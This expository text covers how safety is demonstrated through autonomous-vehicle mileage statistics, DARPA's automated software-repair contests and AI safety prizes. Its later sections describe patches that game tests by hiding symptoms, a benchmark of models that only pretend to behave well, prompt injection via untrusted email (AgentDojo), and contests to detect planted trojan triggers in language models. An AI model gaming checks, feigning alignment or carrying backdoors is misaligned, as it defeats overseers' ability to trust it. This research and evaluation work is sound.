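Stanley drove 418 miles without a failure before the 2005 qualifying event, which gives a better bound of at most one failure every 139 miles. A car that failed that often would finish the 132-mile desert course only 39% of the time. Even Stanford's long testing could not show, at this level of confidence, that its car was more likely than not to finish.

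Deaths are much rarer than breakdowns, so testing for them takes far more driving. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that it was at least as safe, a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, which is about 4.6 million laps of DARPA's 60-mile course.

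That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's estimates for three standards of proof, all at 95% confidence.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures in testing | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it is similar to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
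| Rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row requires so many miles because estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. The last row allows a one-in-five chance that the test will miss a real improvement. If the car were only 5% safer than people, the distance needed to show a lower death rate would rise to 215 billion miles.

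### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive in ordinary use. A member of a mailing list on system safety remarked that about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Thomas (2016) replied, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, that the cars had to meet the same conditions as human drivers, and just as often. The Urban Challenge had no pedestrians, so a car could have driven 275 million miles there without giving any direct evidence of whether it would stop for one.

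The formula also assumes that the car stays the same. Stanford stopped adding features well before the 2005 race, but a company that sells rides keeps updating its software, and each update could introduce a fault that earlier driving could not have revealed. Pooling miles from several versions is reasonable only if the changes are small or mostly improvements.

Someone must also notice every failure. DARPA staff paused some cars in 2007, so a run without a collision did not necessarily count, statistically, as a run without a failure. And the conditions must not be chosen by someone trying to make the car fail, as a hostile tester would be.

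The miles still count after one failure, but the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The required mileage also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components instead of 95%, which would cut the 275 million miles to about 64 million. The human benchmark also changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars protected their occupants better in crashes.

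Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them to the public. They recommended adding simulation, tests of particular scenarios and limited pilot services, along with regulations designed to change as evidence came in. They also warned that some uncertainty would remain when the public started using the cars, which is more or less what happened.

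### Testing with a person at the wheel

For years, most of the evidence from public roads came from cars with a trained person ready to take over, which California required by law. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles this way between 2009 and 2015 and were involved in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. Human drivers would have had about one reported injury over the same distance, and so few injuries are far from enough for a useful comparison. The engineers learned more from the supervised miles than those totals suggest, because after a driver took over, they could work out what the car would have done by itself.

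This method depends on the person paying attention. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been looking at a phone, on which she was streaming a television show, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019) reports that the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking were switched off while Uber's system was driving.

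The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. But it blamed Uber too, for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failing to address the complacency that comes from watching a machine drive. It also found Arizona's oversight insufficient.

Uber was both running the tests and supervising the people who were supposed to make them safe. DARPA removed this kind of conflict of interest in 2003 when it took over the emergency stop. A company in Uber's position pays for precautions immediately but doesn't see the accidents they prevent, so it is easily tempted to economise. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with the victim's family. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful, but evidently not always a strong enough one. The NTSB asked the federal government to review companies'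 safety plans before allowing tests on public roads.

In 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse. Cruise stopped its driverless operations that October. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), says that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down whole programmes.

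In the Urban Challenge, a car could touch two others and still rank fourth. On public roads, one terrible crash could put a company out of business, even if another driver had started it. That risk gives companies a strong incentive to avoid crashes that make the news, but it has little to do with how often their cars crash. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 Cruise crashes in driverless operation that were serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. Without good mileage figures from Cruise, they could not tell whether that number was high or low.

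### Counting crashes per mile

In 2014, California began requiring companies testing driverless cars to report crashes. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), introduced a similar rule nationwide in 2021. It wanted the reports mainly to find defects, so they are hard to use for comparisons with human drivers. Until 2025, companies had to report even minor scrapes, whereas people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police.

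Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the reports. They removed duplicates and kept only real crashes on public roads with the automation driving, which left 736 from 2021 to 2024. From these, they kept the 159 that they judged a reasonable person would have called the police about. Only Waymo published enough mileage data for them to calculate a crash rate.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles without a human driver, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for people driving in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where its cars had driven very few miles. The comparison left out motorways, where Waymo did not yet carry passengers without a driver. The study is a preprint, and its results depend on a judgement about what people would report, but the researchers had no obvious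 reason to favour Waymo.

The newest figures come from Waymo itself and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The company compares these figures with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
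| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo counts every crash regardless of who caused it, and publishes the data so others can check it. Its methods follow *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% less common than for human drivers. The study found no type of crash in which Waymo was significantly worse.

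The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it includes an allowance for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are defensible. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers by its own method and about 76% fewer by the other, so the advantage holds under both, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

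Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nearly half the driverless Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' sample had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless cars from several companies with crashes of human-driven cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had people in it, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. They can't explain all of Waymo's advantage, though, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as crashes that hurt someone.

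The average human driver is also not a very high standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo's figures also pool many software versions, exclude motorways and come from cities with little snow. They are good evidence of Waymo's record in those places, weaker evidence of how it would do in a new city, and no evidence about other companies.

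### Why deaths are still hard to count

Deaths remain the hardest outcome to measure. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, while human drivers were involved in 4,895 over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. (This rate counts vehicles in fatal crashes, not people killed, so it is not directly comparable with the 1.09 above.) With no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 6 per 100 million, nearly three times the human rate. If Waymo's cars had been as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

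At the same human rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal involvements. Waymo would need to have had no more than one to be significantly below that rate. The company says it still has too few miles to test deaths separately, so it groups them with serious injuries. In August 2026, a car in Dallas knocked a man into a driverless Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A crash like that counts as a fatal involvement even if the Waymo could have done nothing to prevent it.

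### Who did the work

No prize paid for this evidence. Three kinds of institution produced most of it, and each had gaps that the others partly filled.

Regulators obtained the crash reports, which companies had little reason to volunteer. They can also act on dangerous driving behavior before it shows up in the crash rate. In Austin, the school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars around school buses, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, saying it had already installed a fix across the fleet. But most of the incidents NHTSA is now reviewing happened after the fix, and in November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out why, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis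 recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo had also issued a recall in June, for driving past ramp closures into construction sites.

A fleet can have a much lower injury rate than human drivers and still mishandle school buses, because it drives only a tiny part of its miles near buses with their lights flashing. A parent can learn very little about how the cars behave around those buses from an average over 271 million miles.

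Regulators still depend on companies for much of what they know. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, so a company with a bad record has a reason to keep its mileage private. IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every fleet to report its mileage monthly. Companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to work out from these descriptions which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. The model's output matched the data in only 7 of them, apparently because it followed the company's wording.

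Liability provides a partial check, since an insurer risks its own money when it decides whether to pay. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88% less frequent than for human drivers overall, and bodily-injury claims were 92% less frequent. Against newer human-driven cars with modern safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage is not only due to its cars being newer. The insurer Swiss Re led an earlier study of this kind and worked with Waymo on this one, so the research was not fully independent.

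Waymo, as the operator, drove the miles needed to show that its cars were safe. In 2020 it drove only about 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver. Even a perfect record over that distance could not have ruled out one failure every 25,000 miles. By 2024 it was driving 20.9 million miles a year there. Before each software release, Waymo uses a "safety case", a structured argument backed by tests and simulation, to decide whether the system is safe enough. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Only driving on real roads could show whether such predictions were correct.

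## DARPA's later contests for automatic software repair

DARPA later ran two contests in which entrants built machines to defend software by finding and repairing security flaws without human help. Software is much cheaper to test than cars. Judges can run the same attack on a repaired program as often as they like and use thousands of automatic tests to check that it still works. But a program that survives every attack in a contest may still be vulnerable to one that nobody tried.

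### Attack and defence in the Cyber Grand Challenge

The Cyber Grand Challenge ran from 2014 to 2016. More than a hundred teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Over 96 rounds, their machines ran identical sets of small programs with flaws built in. Each machine could attack its rivals' copies and patch its own. The top three teams won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000, according to Linux Today's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem*. DARPA also paid some costs in advance. Team Shellphish reports in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) that after qualifying it received $750,000 to build its machine, the same amount it later won for third place.

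A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so the organisers could not reward security alone. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain that they multiplied three terms instead:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1. It fell if a patch broke the program's functions, slowed it down or made it use more memory, though the first 5% of extra time or memory carried no penalty. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program during the round and 1 if any did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals that the team successfully attacked. The three numbers were multiplied, so a patch that ruined the program scored zero, however secure it was.

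Installing a patch also took the program out of service for one round, which scored zero. If a team had found no attack of its own on a program and no rival had broken into it, leaving the program unpatched earned 2 points a round. Patching it lost those 2 points for one round and saved 1 point in each later round when an attack would otherwise have succeeded. Patching as a precaution therefore raised the team's total only if it prevented successful attacks in more than two rounds.

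Rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 programs, so precautionary patches often lost points. A blog post, *the only winning move* (2016), used DARPA's data to calculate that a machine that did nothing would have placed third. It would have scored 258,500 points (after DARPA multiplied the formula by 100), against 270,042 for the winner, Mayhem. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because some attacks that failed against patched programs might have worked against unpatched ones.

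In the qualifying round, DARPA had also used its own attacks, and a machine scored zero on any program where it blocked none of them. DARPA dropped these attacks in the final because they were unlikely to work once teams began changing the programs. As a result, a team lost no points for an unrepaired flaw unless a rival found it.

Failed attacks carried no penalty either, so some teams launched ones that were little more than guesses. One team put endless loops in its attacks to slow down its victims' other programs.

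DARPA kept the exact performance formula secret to stop teams from gaming it, much as it had done with the weights for traffic offences in 2007. Price and colleagues concluded that the secrecy caused too much confusion and that some teams had modelled the measurements wrongly.

The teams also had limited practice. DARPA connected to each team's machine at unannounced times for sessions of about half an hour. These helped both the teams and DARPA find mistakes, and DARPA's *Event FAQ* records that trials exposed an error in the organisers' system. But the sessions were too short to show how a machine would cope with a full contest, and Team Shellphish reports that several machines showed signs of overload in the final. Mayhem won even though it did nothing for about the last 30 rounds.

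### Real software and paid computing

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with the health research agency ARPA-H. It used real open-source software instead of the small, purpose-built programs of the 2016 contest, and it encouraged teams to use large language models, which had not been available then. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final.

The fullest account is *SoK* by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who had access to the contest's database and all seven finalists' code. They include members of the winning team, two other finalist teams and the company that organised the contest for DARPA, so they had excellent information but also a stake in the contest's reputation.

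The final lasted about 143 hours and covered 53 projects. The organisers and their partners paid for each team to spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. For development, each finalist also received $100,000 of computing and $50,000 of model credits from each of three AI companies, according to *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). This push funding removed much of the cost of competing. The final's prizes were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, out of $29.5 million for the whole contest.

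The organisers scored 48 of the projects, which they based on 24 real programs, including the network analyser Wireshark and the file-transfer tool curl. They planted 63 flaws, most written by hand, so that a language model could not just reproduce the answer from its training data. A system had to search the whole program in some projects and find flaws that a recent code change had introduced or exposed in others.

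At least eight projects contained no planted flaw, so a system could score on them only by finding a real flaw that the organisers had not known about. The teams did not know the projects or the flaws in advance. The rules also barred them from comparing the contest's code with the public version, which would have shown what the organisers had changed.

### Points for repairs and penalties for false claims

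A system could submit four kinds of work. The table gives the points from DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025).

| Submission | Points if correct | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a flaw: an input that reliably crashes the program | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| Patch: a change to the code that removes the flaw | 3 to 6 | 0 |
| Review: a verdict on whether a reported flaw is real | 0.5 to 1 | 0 |
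| Bundle: a claim that a proof, patch or report concerns the same flaw | Up to 7 | Down to −4 |

The value of a proof, patch or review fell steadily to half its maximum by the deadline. A patch was worth three times as much as a proof because it saves a software maintainer more work. For a flaw that the organisers also described in a report, a perfect and immediate response could earn 2 + 6 + 1 + 7 = 16 points.

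The value of a bundle containing both a proof and a patch was

½ × (proof + patch) + b

where b is a bonus of 3 if the bundle also correctly includes a report. The maximum is therefore ½ × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7. If any link was wrong, the team lost the value of the bundle instead of gaining it. Zhang and colleagues give the maximum loss as 7 points, but the scoring guide sets b to zero for a wrong bundle, which limits the loss to 4. The usual loss was probably smaller still. Seven of the eight wrong bundles in the final failed because the patch itself had failed. Such a patch is worth nothing, so a bundle of that kind with a proof could cost at most 1 point.

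False claims also reduced a team's score through an accuracy multiplier, which DARPA defined as

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the team's counted submissions on a project that were accurate. DARPA multiplied the team's total for that project by this number.

| Accurate submissions | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 75% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 10% | 66% |

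The penalty was small for a team that made a few mistakes but grew quickly for one that made many. Suppose a team's system has made five accurate submissions on a project, worth 20 points, and could also submit a doubtful patch worth 6. If the patch is wrong, accuracy falls to five in six and the team loses only 0.015 points, so submitting it raises the expected score if it has a better than 1 in 390 chance of being right. After five wrong submissions, the next error would lose the team about half a point, and the patch would need roughly a 1 in 13 chance. The multiplier therefore discouraged mass guessing but still let teams benefit from submitting a few patches that were unlikely to be right.

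Some errors didn't count against a team's accuracy. A team could submit several proofs of the same flaw. It could also resubmit a patch that had failed the program's ordinary tests, because human developers do this all the time.

The formula was weakest on projects where a team had found no real flaws, because there were no points to multiply. A system that submitted a hundred false alarms about sound code scored zero, the same as one that correctly submitted nothing. The scoring therefore didn't punish false alarms on the projects without planted flaws, which tested whether systems could find unknown ones.

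The reviews were a better test of this. The organisers sent out 13 reports of possible flaws, five of them false. A system that called every report true would have got eight right, and the best team on this task got ten. Three teams, including the winner, called a report true only when they found matching evidence, and never called one false. This was a sensible way to avoid penalties, but it would not help a maintainer dismiss false reports.

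### What changed after the semi-final

DARPA used the semi-final in August 2024 to test the contest as well as the entrants. The semi-final's rules, described in Trail of Bits' *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), required teams to submit a proof of the flaw with each patch, which put systems that were good at repair but poor at attack at a disadvantage. In the final, a team could submit a patch without a proof. The organisers then tested the patch against every known proof of that flaw, including their own and those from rival teams, and gave it no points if any of them still worked.

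The semi-final had also required teams to do a lot of engineering for each program. For the final, the organisers switched to the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's existing service for testing open-source software.

DARPA was much more open about scoring than it had been in 2016. The *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) began as a draft for public comment in December 2023, and the guide for the final printed the scoring formulas. Published formulas are easier to exploit, so DARPA also listed forbidden tricks. If a program released the same memory twice, for example, a system was not allowed to fix it by deleting every instruction to release memory. Teams that tried to collect points without repairing flaws risked disqualification.

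Teams had to take part in three unscored rehearsals before the final. The rehearsals covered two projects in April 2025, 15 in May and 30 in June, with a new budget for each round. In the last rehearsal, as in the final, each system received up to eight projects at once. The rehearsals used a separate set of projects from the final, so teams could practice the format without seeing the test. After each rehearsal, teams received their systems' data and could fix their systems before the next round.

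### What decided the ranking

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) compares these rates with 37% and 25% in the semi-final. Part of the rise may reflect the new rules and projects. DARPA had also first announced 70 planted flaws, and correcting the number to 63 raised the share found from 77% to 86%.

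The table uses figures from Zhang and colleagues. Spending covers computing and language models during the final only.

| Team | Score | Patches judged accurate | Points lost to inaccuracy | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 84% | 0.4 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 79% | 0.6 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 32% | 16.3 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 23% | 13.5 | $75,400 |
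| Shellphish | 135.9 | 100% | 0.1 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 75% | 0.3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 33% | 1.1 | $7,800 |

Reliability explains most of the gaps between teams, as it had in the desert races. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring throughout the final, while Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems largely stopped partway through, probably because Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once built. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory on its main computer and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug earned more points for proofs than any team except Atlanta, but a bug in how its system submitted patches left it in sixth place. The rehearsals evidently did not expose these problems, perhaps because they were smaller than the final.

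The accuracy penalty made one difference to the rankings. Theori would have finished second without it, so losing 16.3 points cost the team $1.5 million. The penalty was still fairly lenient. Fuzzing Brain finished ahead of Shellphish even though 46 of its 60 counted patches were inaccurate and all 11 of Shellphish's were accurate. In ordinary use, a maintainer who had to read 46 bad patches to find 14 good ones might well have preferred Shellphish's system.

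Zhang and colleagues also tested how hard the planted flaws were to find and repair. Fuzzing, a long-established technique that feeds a program altered inputs until it crashes, found 34 of the 63. Two fairly simple patching tools, given a proof of each flaw, correctly repaired 31 and 33. The researchers estimate that a system applying such methods reliably would have finished in the top three. However, they tested each method under ideal conditions, and much of the contest's difficulty was keeping everything running for 143 hours.

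Language models did seem to help find flaws. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, many of them in recent code changes or behind checks that random inputs rarely pass. The study did not test the systems with individual parts switched off, so its results don't show how much the models contributed.

The costs are also less clear than DARPA's announcement suggests. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000 and about $152 for each successful proof, patch, review or bundle. That implies about 2,360 successes, but the study counts only 590 distinct submissions, including incorrect ones. By that count, each success would have cost at least $600. DARPA may have included duplicates, since Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 for each accurate patch, including the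 search for flaws but not the two years of development.

### Patches that passed the tests and were still wrong

To count as a repair, a patch had to stop the known attacks without breaking the program's ordinary tests. A patch can pass these checks and still be wrong, and Zhang and colleagues measured how often that happened. For their two simple tools, they had experts read the patches that had passed all the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and 26 of 57 from a small tool that Team Atlanta had built. The underlying models date from 2025, and newer ones may well make fewer such mistakes.

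Some of the rejected patches only hid the symptom, though the patched programs would not have crashed during the tests. For example, a tool might stop an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, leaving the underlying fault in place. A patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. Another stopped a program from releasing memory it no longer needed, so its memory use would gradually grow.

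The finalists' patches faced a stricter test, because they had to withstand attacks from every team and DARPA planned further review after the round. The study still puts the share of wrong patches at 16% to 21% for the top two teams. The range comes from the contest's accuracy scores, which also count patches that failed automatic checks, so the share that a maintainer would have mistaken for correct is probably lower.

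Several of the more accurate teams added their own checks. They tested each patch against several proofs, asked a language model to criticise it, or attacked the patched program again for a few minutes. Shellphish attacked each patched program for five minutes, which may help explain its perfect record, although it also submitted few patches.

### From the contest to ordinary use

The contest's systems found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, spread across ten open-source projects, and patched 12 of them. DARPA's announcement in August 2025 had counted 18 found and 11 patched. The organisers began reporting the flaws privately to the projects' maintainers so they could fix them before attackers found out.

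DARPA also required the contest's finalists to publish their systems for anyone to use. Of the 2016 finalists, only Shellphish had published its system by the following January. In 2025, four teams released their code on the day of the results, and the others were to follow. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated their systems into software relevant to critical infrastructure, which gave teams a reason to keep working after the final.

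There is little evidence so far that maintainers routinely use the finalists' systems. The entrants built them for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per project, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers who need something cheap that runs on one machine. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests include a track with tight computing limits, and that organisers work with maintainers from the start to plan for adoption. Some of these researchers are developing OSS-CRS, a common platform to make the systems easier to run and combine.

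Newer language models may also have made parts of these systems unnecessary. The study cites striking results in early 2026 from general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and predicts that stronger models will allow simpler designs. It argues that conventional tools will still be needed to check the models' output, since models can report flaws that don't exist or give different answers on different runs. If so, the contest's methods for testing patches may stay useful for longer than the systems that won it.

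## Prizes for AI safety ideas, benchmarks and inspections

The judges in DARPA's software contests could test a patch by attacking it. But much AI safety research consists of ideas about systems that don't exist yet, so the sponsors of the first safety prizes had nothing to test and had experts read the entries and pick the best. Later sponsors looked for safety problems whose solutions a computer could score, and a few have offered money for finished work or for adopting a safety practice.

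### Prizes judged by experts

In November 2017, Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano announced the AI Alignment Prize for new work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They planned to pay $5,000. By the end of the year they had received more than 40 entries, which they judged solely by their own opinion, and they paid $15,000 to six winners. They added the extra $10,000 after reading the entries, so it can't have attracted any entrants. Scott Garrabrant won $5,000 for a classification of the ways Goodhart's law can operate, which became a standard reference in the field. The organisers ran three more rounds.

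In January 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Christiano, offered prizes for work on a narrower problem called eliciting latent knowledge. ARC's example was an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the system's internal calculations may register the theft while a person watching the screen sees nothing wrong. ARC wanted a way to train the system to report the theft rather than what the person would believe.

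ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a proposal. Its researchers judged each one by looking for a situation in which it would fail, and rejected it if they found one. They received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of up to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody solved the problem. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) describes the earlier prize as "more pedagogical", so ARC seems to have valued it mostly for teaching people about the problem.

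Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues launched the Inverse Scaling Prize in June 2022 to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Larger models usually do better. One winning task required a model to end a famous saying with an unusual word, and larger models were more likely to repeat the familiar version. The organisers tested each entry on models of several sizes, and reviewers then judged how important and surprising the result was. The purse was $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000. The reviewers thought none of the roughly 100 entries deserved a first or second prize, so the organisers paid only eleven third prizes of $5,000 each.

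Most of the winning results did not hold for larger models. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested larger models on the eleven tasks and found that performance kept falling with size on only four of them. On six, it fell and then rose again. The winners had measured real effects in the models of 2022, but a sponsor could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from them about how more advanced systems would fail.

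*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 in late 2022 for work on goal misgeneralisation and corrigibility. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. The organisers received 118 entries and gave seven winners between $5,000 and $16,000 each and five honourable mentions $1,000 each.

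Entrants could submit an essay of about 500 words, and students did the first round of judging. A researcher who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize warned that this would look fishy to established scientists, and that the damage to the field's reputation could offset much of the benefit even if the judging was fair. The Royal Agricultural Society's medals attracted inventors because buyers respected the society. A young field has less of a reputation to attract entrants with, and offering a large prize for a short essay may damage it further.

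Open Philanthropy (2023), a large funder of AI safety work, planned to pay $225,000 for six essays that could change its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. This is one of the few cases where expert judgement is clearly the right test, because the sponsor knows best whether an essay changed its views, although the new views could be less accurate.

### Prizes for building the tests

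SafeBench rewarded people for writing benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, ran the contest with money from Schmidt Sciences and announced the results in 2025 in its newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. The contest drew nearly 100 entries. The judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily others could evaluate the measurements. They awarded the full $250,000 in three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000.

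Cybench, one of the three top winners, tests models on forty professional-level hacking exercises. The US and British governments' AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already tested leading models with it when the prize was announced. AgentDojo, another top winner, tests whether an AI agent that reads untrusted text, such as a stranger's email, will follow instructions hidden in it. Poser, a second-prize winner, consists of 324 pairs of models in which one is consistently well behaved and the other only pretends to be. The challenge is to identify which is which by examining their internal workings.

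These benchmarks are more useful than most of the essays, since other people can run them and nobody had to guess whether an idea would work. It is less clear how much of this work the prize caused, because academics ordinarily write benchmark papers and some of the winning teams would probably have written theirs anyway.

Benchmarks also differ in what a better score means. A model that does better on Cybench is more capable of hacking, so training models to do well on it would make them more dangerous. AgentDojo measures something closer to safety, but a company could train a model against its 600 or so test cases without making it resist new attacks. The judges could assess how well a benchmark was built, but not how useful it would remain once companies had a reason to score well on it.

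### How reliably can experts judge safety research?

There is little direct evidence on whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) provides the best so far. It tested models on 92 pairs of proposals that experts had labelled to show which was better. The best model picked the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human judge. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it, so sponsors can't yet hand the judging to a model.

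For human judges, 77% is much better than chance but leaves a lot of room for error in a large contest. Suppose judges compared 118 entries in pairs, in a knockout tournament of seven rounds. If every comparison were as hard as those in *TASTE*, the best entry would win with probability

0.77⁷ ≈ 0.16

With three judges voting on each pair, the chance of a correct choice would rise to about 87% and the best entry's chance of winning to about 36%. That assumes the judges make independent mistakes, which is optimistic for people who have read the same papers. Judges in real contests should do better, because many entries are weak enough for any expert to reject. But the calculation still gives sponsors a reason to split the purse when they rely on judges' opinions. ARC's 32 prizes in 2022 probably went to most of the best proposals, even if its ranking of them was poor. However, split prizes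 may produce less novel ideas, as happened in the software contest described in the first section.

The 77% also measures agreement with other experts, not whether the experts are right about which proposals will make AI systems safer. For most alignment research, nobody will know that for years.

### Planted faults with known answers

Organisers can avoid relying on opinion by planting faults themselves, as DARPA later did with the 63 flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge. The Trojan Detection Challenges of 2022 and 2023, which Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues ran at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, applied this method to neural networks. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

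The 2022 contest had a purse of $50,000. In its detection track, entrants received a collection of networks and rated how likely each was to contain a trojan. The organisers scored entrants on how often they rated a network with a trojan above a clean one. Another track rewarded trojans that were hard to detect.

The 2023 contest offered $30,000 and used language models. Entrants received a list of unwanted outputs and had to find the triggers that produced them. They often found text that made the model produce the right output, but seldom the text the organisers had planted. Narek Maloyan and colleagues report that the best teams scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for matching the planted triggers, roughly what they would have got by guessing similar sentences.

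An ordinary test would have missed this, because the triggers that entrants found did work. The organisers could measure the gap only because they had planted the original triggers. A company that suspects a hidden behaviour in its own model has no list of triggers to check against, so if it finds one that works, it still doesn't know how many others there are. Planted trojans may also be easier or harder to find than any that arise in ordinary training.

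### Predicting a network's output from its weights

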